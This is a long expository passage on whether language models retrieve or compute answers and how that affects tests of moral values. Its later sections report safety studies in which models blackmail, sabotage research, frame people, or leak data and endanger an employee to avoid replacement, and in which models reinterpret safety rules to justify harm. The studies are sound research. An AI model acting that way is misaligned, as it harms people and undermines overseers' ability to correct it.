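Researchers can test causation by changing the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger. When practice questions made up 0.1% of the training text, the models first tended to choose the country that appeared more often in training, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. Evening out how often each country appeared in the ordinary text made the first phase much weaker. This is good evidence that frequency caused the early preference for more common countries, although choosing documents to even out the counts also changed the mix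 of topics in the training text.

The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger open model. At its earliest public checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training), frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong. The model later learned to compare countries' areas correctly, so a frequency effect in one version of a model may be absent from the next.

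Editing the training text can also show why a stock phrase works. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced "think step by step", a common instruction in prompts, with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, in part of Olmo-3-7B's training text. The edit raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 6% to 17% when the prompt said "Think duck duck goose". The score with the usual phrase also rose, from 12% to 15%, so some of the first gain may have had another cause. Most of it probably came from the texts in which the new phrase appeared, since the phrase itself contains no advice about reasoning.

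Researchers could test the spike in the flood prompt with a similar edit, swapping 49% and 50% throughout the training text to see whether the spike moves to 49%. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general procedure for such experiments, in which researchers rewrite selected documents and retrain an open model from an early checkpoint instead of from the beginning. Even so, this takes far more computation than counting words.

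### Completing the famous text

When a jump occurs at a famous wording or scenario, the tester can give the model the opening and see whether it supplies the rest. In the riddle study, models that recalled a riddle better did worse on an altered version of it, as expected if they were retrieving the answer.

A model can easily complete some texts it has never seen. Almost any reader would continue "a runaway trolley is heading towards five people tied to the" with "tracks". The tester therefore needs long completions and a comparison with newly written passages in the same style. If the model continues the new passages almost as accurately as a famous one, its success with the famous passage is weak evidence of memorisation.

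A model's failure to reproduce a text is also hard to interpret. A tuned model may paraphrase or decline to reproduce a published text that it could recite. It may also have learned the outline of a story without memorizing any one version, which is likely for the trolley problem because so many writers have retold it. For such stories, the tester can leave out the numbers and ask the model to fill them in. If it supplies five people and one person, it has learned the template. This test doesn't work for a bare number such as 50%, which has no surrounding text to complete.

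### Base and tuned versions

A jump that appears in the base model must come from general training, while one that appears only in the tuned model probably comes from tuning. Ansari's comparison of random-number choices suggested that models avoid multiples of ten mainly because of tuning. Both models should receive the same prompt, including any worked examples, so that a change of format cannot explain the difference.

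Comparing a single pair of models may mislead. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an OLMo model that researchers tuned three times on the same instruction data with different random seeds. Its scores for the framing effect, a change of choice when the same options are described differently, were 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. Scores also varied with the tuning data. The score for the endowment effect, which in people means valuing a thing more because one owns it, averaged −0.55 after tuning on one data set and −0.15 after tuning on another. A jump might likewise disappear if a developer repeated the tuning with a different seed, so it is worth testing several tuned copies.

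This check is rarely possible for the leading models because their developers seldom release the base versions. It is also becoming harder to interpret. The training text for recent base models can include written-out reasoning, as it did for Olmo-3-7B, so a base model may already behave in some ways like an assistant.

### Longer reasoning

The tester can repeat the sweep and allow the model more reasoning. If the jump shrinks, the stored response mainly affected quick answers, and the model has another method that can override it. If the jump stays, the result is ambiguous, because a jump caused by a learned convention or a loose reading of round numbers could also remain after more reasoning.

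Extra reasoning does not always reduce a model's dependence on familiar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and quantities in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics with invented ones, while keeping the logic of the questions the same. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 percentage points higher on the real versions at low reasoning effort, and 4.4 points higher at both medium and high effort. The gap remained at every setting, though its changes between settings were too small to be reliable.

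A model may also write its reasoning to fit an answer it already has. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), researchers supplied an answer with each problem and found that models relied on it even when other cues conflicted with it or the prompt warned against it. Supplying the answer is artificial, but a famous answer recalled from training might have a similar influence. To check, the tester can cut the reasoning off at several points and ask for the answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the reasoning probably did little to produce it.

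### Neurons that calculate

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. A neuron can be active during a task without affecting the answer, so researchers test its effect by changing its activity while the model runs. In activation patching, they record activity on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. For the flood prompt, a tester could record activity at 49% and insert it at 50%, one part of the model at a time. If replacing the activity in one small part makes the model choose the gamble again, the jump depends on that part. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a spike at a round number, but related experiments exist.

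Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, patched four open models as they answered arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out steps. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Simple rules described 91% of these neurons. For example, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to whether a number was even.

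A few such rules can together pick out an answer that no single rule contains. In an invented example, one neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180 and another promotes answers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third responds to a first number in the 220s and a second in the 60s, which puts the answer between 151 and 169 and rules out 178. A fourth promotes answers that are not multiples of 4, which leaves 158. In the real models, each neuron only slightly raises the probability of the answers it promotes, and the correct answer becomes the most probable because many neurons promote it.

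The experiments support this account. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially about 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums to which their rule applied and by less on other sums. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They studied immediate answers in models that treat numbers of up to about three digits as single tokens, so a model that handles one digit at a time may work differently.

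If a model uses many rules of this kind, its response curve may be slightly uneven wherever a rule starts or stops applying, such as at 150 or 180. Those edges don't have to fall on familiar numbers, which is another reason to include placebo values in a sweep.

### Neurons that favour a digit or a number

Numbers in ordinary text start with low digits more often than high ones. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) gave open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models still wrote too many low digits, especially 1. When they made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be low.

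The preference for low digits emerged mostly in the last layers. Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On a task that involved finding roots to the nearest whole number, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Some errors also disappeared. For 366k + 9029 = 14885, one model had answered k = 161, but after the change it gave the correct answer, 16.

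Overall accuracy barely improved, however. On the same root task, the change corrected 5.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but the model's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so the change must also have turned about 5.8% of its answers from right to wrong. The neurons clearly influence which digits the model writes, but the experiment gives little reason to think they cause most of its mistakes. The experiment also concerns the digits a model produces, so it bears more on heaping than on a spike. The neurons' preferences closely matched digit frequencies in a training collection (a correlation of 0.95), though Shao and colleagues note that proving the text caused these preferences would require changing the text during training.

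*When Every Choice Is Correct* traces a preference for a whole number to a single neuron in Qwen3-4B. The edit that changed the model's choice from 17 to 15 lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49% and raised that of 15 from 40% to 51%. The model was close to undecided on that prompt before the edit, and none of the edits tested on 17 other prompts changed its top choice.

Switching the neuron off had a much larger effect when the prompt asked for a number from 1 to 40. Across new wordings, it raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%, while switching off any of 100 randomly chosen neurons barely changed the probability of 17. This suggests that 17 remained a strong candidate in the wider range and that the neuron helped suppress it. The model's preference for 17 is therefore probably not tied to the phrase "between 1 and 30", even though the share dropped to 2% with the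 wider range. The study does not show where the preference came from in training.

### Internal activity during trolley problems

There is much less evidence about model internals for moral dilemmas. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* describes an exploratory audit using Transluce, a tool that lists the neurons most active on a prompt, with automatically written descriptions of what they respond to. The audit covered 54 moral prompts, including 31 trolley problems that all set five lives against one. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite advice in 11.

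For every type of prompt, about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in the list for the trolley problems and ninth for the other dilemmas and the role-playing scenarios. But the researchers only observed the neurons and did not change their activity. Neurons that respond to moral language would be active whether the model was weighing lives or reciting a familiar argument, so the ranking cannot be used to tell which it was doing.

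The audit cites other studies in which changing internal activity related to morality did change models' answers. This shows that the activity influences answers, but both a stored verdict and a calculation could depend on it. A sharper experiment would patch only the numbers, by recording how the model represents "one person" and "five people" and swapping the two while it processes the standard switch dilemma. A model that counts lives should then stop recommending the lever, while one that repeats a stored verdict should keep recommending it.

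### Three accounts of what models do

Some of the evidence so far fits retrieval of stored answers, some fits a mixture of memory and procedure, and some fits a collection of narrow rules, which is hard to classify as either retrieval or computation.

The case for stored answers is strongest where there is nothing to work out, as with a birthday or a trivia question. Some evidence also suggests that recall and calculation use different parts of a model. According to *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), a causal analysis from 2023 found that the pathway for arithmetic was at least partly separate from those for retrieving numbers and facts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) starts from an earlier claim that one direction in a model's internal activity can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, and examines whether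 that direction stays the same after further training. If it does, a tester could measure where a prompt containing 50% falls along it. However, these studies compare very different kinds of question, and the differences they report between sums and facts may not appear between 49% and 50% in the same story.

Stored answers cannot explain success on problems that a model has never seen. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a tiny model to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. It saw three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs and solved almost all of the rest after fewer than 50 passes through the training data. For this task, finding a procedure was easier than memorising the answers. When they replaced the correct sums with random outputs, so that the model could only memorise, it reached 87.8% on the training pairs after 1,000 passes and made no progress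 on the others.

Familiar material can also help without supplying the answer. Tighidet and colleagues examined models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented versions of Wikipedia articles. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of these matched the answer for the real version. With riddles, by contrast, most errors came from looking for the old trick. The difference may arise because famous riddles have well-known answers, while the questions about the Wikipedia articles were new.

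A mixture of memory and procedure explains the cipher results well, since GPT-4 could count through the alphabet but did better at a shift of 13. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found a similar mixture in the Pythia models, which could continue patterns of random tokens that they are very unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. A purely symbolic rule, such as "copy whatever followed this sequence last time", would work equally well with any token. So the models had a general ability, but its reliability depended on how familiar the tokens were.

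The bag of heuristics raises a deeper objection to the distinction, because there is no obvious number of inputs a rule must cover before it counts as computation rather than retrieval. The stored fact that 12 × 12 = 144 covers one question. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 applies to about 26,000 of the roughly 500,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 with non-negative answers. Column subtraction covers all 500,000. The neuron's rule is stored in the weights, like the fact, but it applies to many inputs, like a procedure.

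On this view, it is more useful to ask how widely a model's rules apply than whether it retrieves or computes. But enough narrow rules can explain any response curve after the fact. Nikankin and colleagues reduced this risk by predicting which sums the model would do worse on when they switched off particular neurons. Anyone who explains a jump at 50% by a narrow rule should make a similar prediction, such as which other prompts the rule affects.

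### Retrieval and calculation in people

Psychologists have a similar problem with human arithmetic. Most adults remember that 3 × 4 is 12 but have to work out 17 × 6. Response times help distinguish the two, because retrieval is usually fast and calculation takes longer as the number of steps grows. People also answer ties such as 6 × 6 faster than other problems of similar size, and they are more likely to report remembering a small product than a large one.

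Errors can also suggest whether an answer was recalled or calculated. Someone who says 6 × 8 is 42 has probably recalled a neighbouring entry in the multiplication table, 6 × 7, while someone who says 17 × 6 is 92 has probably added 60 and 42 and lost a ten.

None of these signs is decisive. Large products are less practised and harder to calculate, so slower answers fit either explanation. Some psychologists argue that adults solve even sums like 3 + 2 by counting so quickly that it feels like remembering. A person may also remember a product one day and calculate it another. The distinction has remained useful because researchers compare many problems and several kinds of evidence, and don't assume that each answer comes from only one source.

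Response time is less helpful for a model that answers immediately, because it does about the same amount of processing for each token, however hard the question. The number of reasoning tokens is a closer equivalent. For example, o1 used fewer reasoning tokens at a cipher shift of 13.

### Which account fits which task

Stored answers best explain the results for trivia and birthdays. A mixture of retrieval and computation fits better for famous riddles and ciphers. Tests with altered riddles showed that memory influences some models much more than others.

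The best-supported explanation of how open models answer short sums without written steps is that they use narrow rules. This may not apply to the leading models of late 2026 when they write out a long calculation, because the written steps let them reuse simple operations in a general procedure. When models choose a random number, they seem to combine a learned favourite with neurons that adjust it to the range, although the evidence for those neurons comes from a few related models.

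For moral dilemmas, the question is still open. Yang and colleagues found that several models' verdicts were sensitive to the number of lives at stake. This is evidence against a single stored verdict for each type of story, but it fits both a mixture and a set of narrow rules. To distinguish between those two, researchers would need to vary the number of lives in small steps, then use patching at any value where the verdict jumps. An open model would be the best subject, since they could also search its training text for the dilemma.

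## What jumps imply for testing whether values generalize

Researchers usually test a model's values by giving it a list of situations and judging each answer. If the list consists mostly of famous dilemmas, standard wordings and round numbers, it covers the inputs where the model is most likely to retrieve a stored response. The score may be accurate for those inputs but too high for all others.

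In an invented example, a model gives good answers to 95% of familiar scenarios and 70% of unfamiliar ones that raise the same issues and are equally difficult. If 80% of a test's scenarios are familiar, the model scores 90% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). In a job where only 10% of situations are familiar, it would give good answers 72.5% of the time. A second model that gives good answers to 90% of both kinds would also score 90% on the test, but it would be a much better choice for the job.

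Reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar scenarios separately only helps if the test has enough unfamiliar ones. If 20 scenarios in a test of 100 were unfamiliar, the first model's 70% would be 14 of those 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%.

Kilov and colleagues found a difference of this kind in models from 2024 and early 2025. Online participants compared pairs of written moral analyses and judged which better identified the morally important features. On 12 scenarios from published research, four of the six models did better than lay people and none did worse. On 12 scenarios based on an unpublished collection, three did worse and none did better. Based on the fitted scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 53% of comparisons with a lay person's answer on the published scenarios and 41% on the new ones.

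However, the new scenarios also buried the important features among irrelevant details and were written in less morally loaded language. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the decline came from unfamiliarity. On the new scenarios, the models were still as good as lay people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Scenarios can also become familiar because a developer trains a model on them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic did this. The tests give Claude a goal in a fictional setting and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

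The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This only lowered the rate to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with instructions encouraging the AI to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. The discussion was in the visible reply, since hidden reasoning was off in all these data sets.

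The most efficient data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations where the AI gives careful advice to a user who faces a dilemma. The user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
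| Scenarios like the test, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on these tests, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have missed the difference.

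Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that final rewriting, training on advice left the rate at 19%. The quality of the explanations therefore mattered a great deal, and the comparison does not show that training data work better merely because they differ from the test.

A released model shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from it in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Kutasov and colleagues warn, based on the results as a whole, that training on a test's own scenarios can make misbehaviour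 harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

A tester choosing salient values can count how often a scenario appears in web text, but a scenario that is rare on the web may be common in a developer's private training data, which only the developer can check.

One of the Anthropic results looks like a jump at a familiar name. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had one of several randomly chosen names, although the name makes no difference to whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model partly stops acting as the character it learned in safety training and falls back on expectations from text it was trained on earlier, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, the good behaviour was partly tied to a familiar input, and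 a test that always used the name Claude would overstate how widely that behaviour generalizes.

They tried to change those expectations directly by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

### Identical answers, different values

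One reason good answers in training can fail to carry over is that the same answers can fit several values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by support for American culture.

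Both copies then had identical further training, on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. On new topics, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. More questions about the same cheeses could not have revealed which value a model had learned, because both values lead to the same answers. A tester needs cases where the two values lead to different answers, such as an expensive American cheese or a cheap French one.

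Li and colleagues used the same method, which they call model spec midtraining, on a more serious problem. A model spec is a developer's description of how its models should behave, and midtraining comes between general training and training as an assistant. The models first learned from documents that explained a spec's principles, then from simple conversations consistent with those principles. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

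Training on both the documents and conversations with written-out reasoning lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on the conversations alone left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

The email test was held out in format but not in subject. The conversations had none of the test's long documents, tools or hidden opportunities to do harm. But the spec explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and those are the temptations in the test. The result shows that a model can apply explained principles in a new format, but it is weaker evidence about problems that the spec doesn't discuss.

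How much the documents helped also depended on how much other training the model received. With up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. A harder test might still have shown a difference.

Adding explanations to a spec of five bare rules lowered the rate of harmful actions, but so did adding more detailed rules, so the experiments don't show that models need reasons instead of rules. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of that failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

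### Leaving out a whole domain

OpenAI has tested generalization by leaving entire subjects out of training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses. To an otherwise ordinary training run, they added a small number of conversations in which the model was rewarded for honesty, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and similar traits. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation.

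The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from its training data. When the added conversations covered only health, it still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). When they covered everything except health and science, it still improved on health questions graded against criteria written by physicians.

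These two experiments are more informative than the count of 44 because they specify what the training left out. The 44 evaluations overlap in what they measure, so they are not independent successes, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were. Some of the evaluations are public and may have been familiar to the model, but familiarity can't easily explain its lead, because the comparison model came from the same starting point and could have memorized them just as easily.

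But a model can improve in a new domain and still do best on that domain's familiar questions. A health test, for example, might use only textbook cases and round doses. To find out whether the model does better on familiar questions, researchers would have to split the questions within the held-out domain by familiarity, which none of these three projects reports doing.

### Surveys, lotteries and advice

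Testers often measure a trait with simple standard questions and hope that the results help predict how a model will handle real requests. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this for attitudes to risk. They gave 54 models three kinds of task: survey questions, such as how likely the model would be to take a skydiving class; lotteries, which offered a choice between a gamble and a sure payment; and people's own written dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

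The researchers kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful. Models with riskier survey answers tended to give riskier advice, but lottery choices did not predict the advice. Of seven newer models the researchers tested later, five passed the same checks, and their advice loosely fitted the trend.

Survey scores predicted the models' advice, but only modestly. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about five percentage points more often. At the lowest reasoning setting, the scores no longer reliably predicted the advice that models wrote.

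Models' lottery choices did not predict their advice, which matters for anyone planning a sweep. Models often treated small lotteries, with a prize of $10, as mathematics problems and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Because they were computing the answer, a sweep would probably produce a smooth curve, but it would be of little use for predicting how a model will advise someone who is thinking of leaving a job. Raising the prizes to $1,000 or more brought out clearer differences between models, but those choices did not predict advice either. Claude Opus 5, for instance, was fairly adventurous in the survey and cautious with large lotteries.

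A model can work out its answers in one setting and still behave differently in another. If it passes a sweep on the flood prompt, a tester has evidence about rescue plans with stated probabilities, but needs separate evidence about everything else. The lotteries could not be used to test whether familiar numbers mattered, because all of their winning probabilities were familiar (1%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 80%).

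### Which values change together

Developers would also like to predict how training on one value will affect others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then measured the effect on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict.

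Their measure is the share of the possible change that training achieved. If a model acts on a value in 60% of scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, the rate has risen by 20 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5, because the rate has dropped by 30 of a possible 60 points.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these scores, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

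This is a problem for anyone choosing held-out scenarios by reading them. A tester may pick a scenario because its value sounds unlike any in the training, when the model treats it as close to one of them. The tester may also reject a scenario that sounds familiar but that the model treats as different. Internal activity is a better guide, but even a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so it can help a tester choose scenarios but cannot replace running them.

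### Moral performance and moral competence

Good answers alone show what May and his co-authors call moral performance, not moral competence. Suppose two models send a scarce ventilator to the right hospital ward. One compared the patients' chances of survival, and the other chose the ward the prompt mentioned first. Their performance on this case is identical, but only the first has shown any competence.

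The *Nature* roadmap that May wrote with Haas and others calls the difficulty of telling such models apart the "facsimile problem". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the problem of deciding whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap recommends questions that models have not seen before, including a strange family case involving artificial insemination. It also recommends asking the same question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

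Sweeps and altered twins test different parts of moral competence. A sweep checks that a model keeps its answer when an irrelevant detail changes, and an altered twin checks that it changes its answer when a decisive fact does. A model that passes only the sweep could be ignoring the facts, and one that passes only the altered twin could be changing its answer whenever any detail changes.

A model must also rank wrongs consistently. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C, a property called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this in five models with reasoning off. The models repeatedly judged which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles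 at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Seven options leave so much room for contradiction that random choices would fit a ranking in only about one set in 416, so the models' choices were far from random. However, they were also far from stable, since reversing which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases.

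Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But the combined rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their individual sets. The invented figures below show how averaging can produce a ranking even when the individual sets have no consistent one.

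| Set of choices | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, the model mostly judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which forms a cycle. The second row reverses the cycle. Averaging the rows gives a ranking of A, B, C that the model followed in neither row. Averaged response curves can likewise show a pattern that is absent from the individual curves.

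A model can have a ranking without being competent, because it might have learned a stock ranking. It could also put physical harm first by judging the particular examples, without any view about the principles, because people had rated the examples of physical harm as worse than the examples of disloyalty at every level of severity.

### Smooth averages that depend on wording

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) shows that models acting as agents can produce a well-behaved curve and still be seriously inconsistent. The study gave nine models three workplace dilemmas. In the first, a monitoring agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak or wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it as too expensive. In the third, an agent at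 a financial company can answer a customer's question about data policies or only send a link.

Each dilemma had five levels of stakes and five paraphrases that kept the moral facts and numbers the same. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, the rate of choosing an action, averaged over paraphrases, stayed level or moved mainly in one direction as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest.

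The results for individual paraphrases were much less orderly. At a single level of stakes, changing the wording alone moved one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one such difference of more than 50 points. These effects are much larger than those of paraphrasing in Madur's study, possibly because these prompts were longer and the models had to act instead of giving a verdict.

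Consistency in one dilemma did not predict consistency in another. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data-policy question. A low score does not always mean a bad policy, because the scale penalises models that choose each action about half the time, which may be reasonable when a dilemma is a toss-up. The study's three dilemmas are also too few to show how common such differences are. Still, the gap is a good reason to report results for each situation separately, since a single average would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro look mediocre in both.

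### Reasons not to read too much into a jump

A jump may be a small exception to a sound general policy, and GPT-4's spike at a cipher shift of 13 was partly an exception of this kind. A model that acts oddly at 50% may weigh lives sensibly at every other percentage. If so, the tester can judge it by how it acts at nearby percentages.

How much a small exception matters in practice depends on how often people use the value. The number 50 is only one of the 99 whole percentages between 0 and 100, but it comes up in conversation far more than most of them. If a fifth of the questions that state a probability say "50%", and the model has a 24-point spike there, the spike changes the answer to almost 5% of all questions that state a probability. Testers should therefore keep familiar values in their tests, because users will often ask about them and the model's answers matter whether it retrieves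 them or not.

A stock answer can also be the right one. A developer may want a model to refuse blackmail every time, without working out whether it would do some good in a particular case. Someone who describes crushing chest pain should get the standard advice to call an ambulance. Here a fixed response can be safer than a fresh calculation, which might go wrong.

A consistent response can become wrong when the facts change. In the data-policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the information almost every time, whatever the stakes, which is a defensible policy. Libert and colleagues then changed the facts so that one option was clearly better. In some versions, the company's legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer preferred to read the policy online. The model sometimes insisted on giving the information anyway. Its score implies that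 it made the better choice in about 72% of the changed cases, compared with the 50% it would have got by always giving the information. The changed cases work like altered twins, and they reveal a weakness that the model's consistency had hidden.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, raise a different doubt, that low scores can come from the test itself. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. In ordinary written analyses, three leading models covered 68% to 72% of those points, weighted by importance. When asked to write lists as the philosophers had, the models covered 84% to 89%. About 44% of the philosophers' lists were also less general than the benchmark's instructions required, and rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

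A low score on unfamiliar scenarios might therefore reflect how the tester asked, so familiar and unfamiliar questions need the same format and grading. Four much smaller models covered between 81% and 86% of the points, nearly as many as the leading models, and Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. But high scores on lists might also come from a general checklist of harms, consent, fairness and the people affected, which could cover most of what philosophers write about almost any dilemma. Testers could help settle this by changing one decisive fact and checking whether the list changes with it.

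A smooth curve does not show that a model's values are good. A model that valued a rich person's life at twice a poor person's could apply that ratio evenly from 1% to 99%, with no jump at any round number. Sweeps measure whether a model applies its values consistently, so someone still has to judge the values themselves.

### A standard for reporting results

A report on a model's values should let readers tell apart the two models from the start of this section, which both scored 90%. The table adds invented results for them on four more measures.

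| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenarios, good answers | 95% | 90% |
| Matched unfamiliar scenarios, good answers | 70% | 90% |
| Average size of the change between salient values and their neighbours | 18 points | 3 points |
| Average size of the change at placebo values | 3 points | 3 points |
| Famous problem and altered twin both right | 35% | 80% |
| Held-out scenarios, good answers | 61% | 85% |

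The first two rows need similar numbers of scenarios. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 85% requires about 140 scenarios of each kind, and a difference between 95% and 90% requires about 430. Testers should also report how they decided what was familiar, such as by counting text frequencies, asking the model to complete the scenario, or checking the developer's tuning data. Matching scenarios by difficulty is as important as matching them by subject.

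For matched neighbours, the report should average the absolute sizes of the changes, because a rise at 50% and a fall at 100 would otherwise cancel out. Random variation makes this average greater than zero even when there are no jumps. The placebo row shows how much of the average to discount, which in this example is all of the second model's 3 points. Results for each wording should also be available.

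Testers should score a famous problem and an altered version of it as a pair, giving credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always gives the famous answer will get every original right and every altered version wrong, so it would score 0% on pairs but 50% if the results were averaged. Testers should also report separate scores for the originals and the altered versions, to show which ones the model failed.

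For held-out scenarios, the report should state exactly what was new to the model. The email test in the midtraining study had a new format but a familiar subject, while OpenAI's health experiment left out a whole domain. Testing on several sets of scenarios that differ in how closely they resemble the training data would show how quickly good behaviour fades. The developer also needs to disclose whether it trained on anything similar, because outsiders can't tell from a near-zero score such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's for blackmail.

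The report should record how much the model reasoned and how often it said it was being tested, since either could change the results. Some held-out scenarios should stay unpublished. Models may have learned the question about Alice's brothers and sisters within weeks of its publication, and a moral dilemma that appears in a widely read report will soon be familiar to them too.
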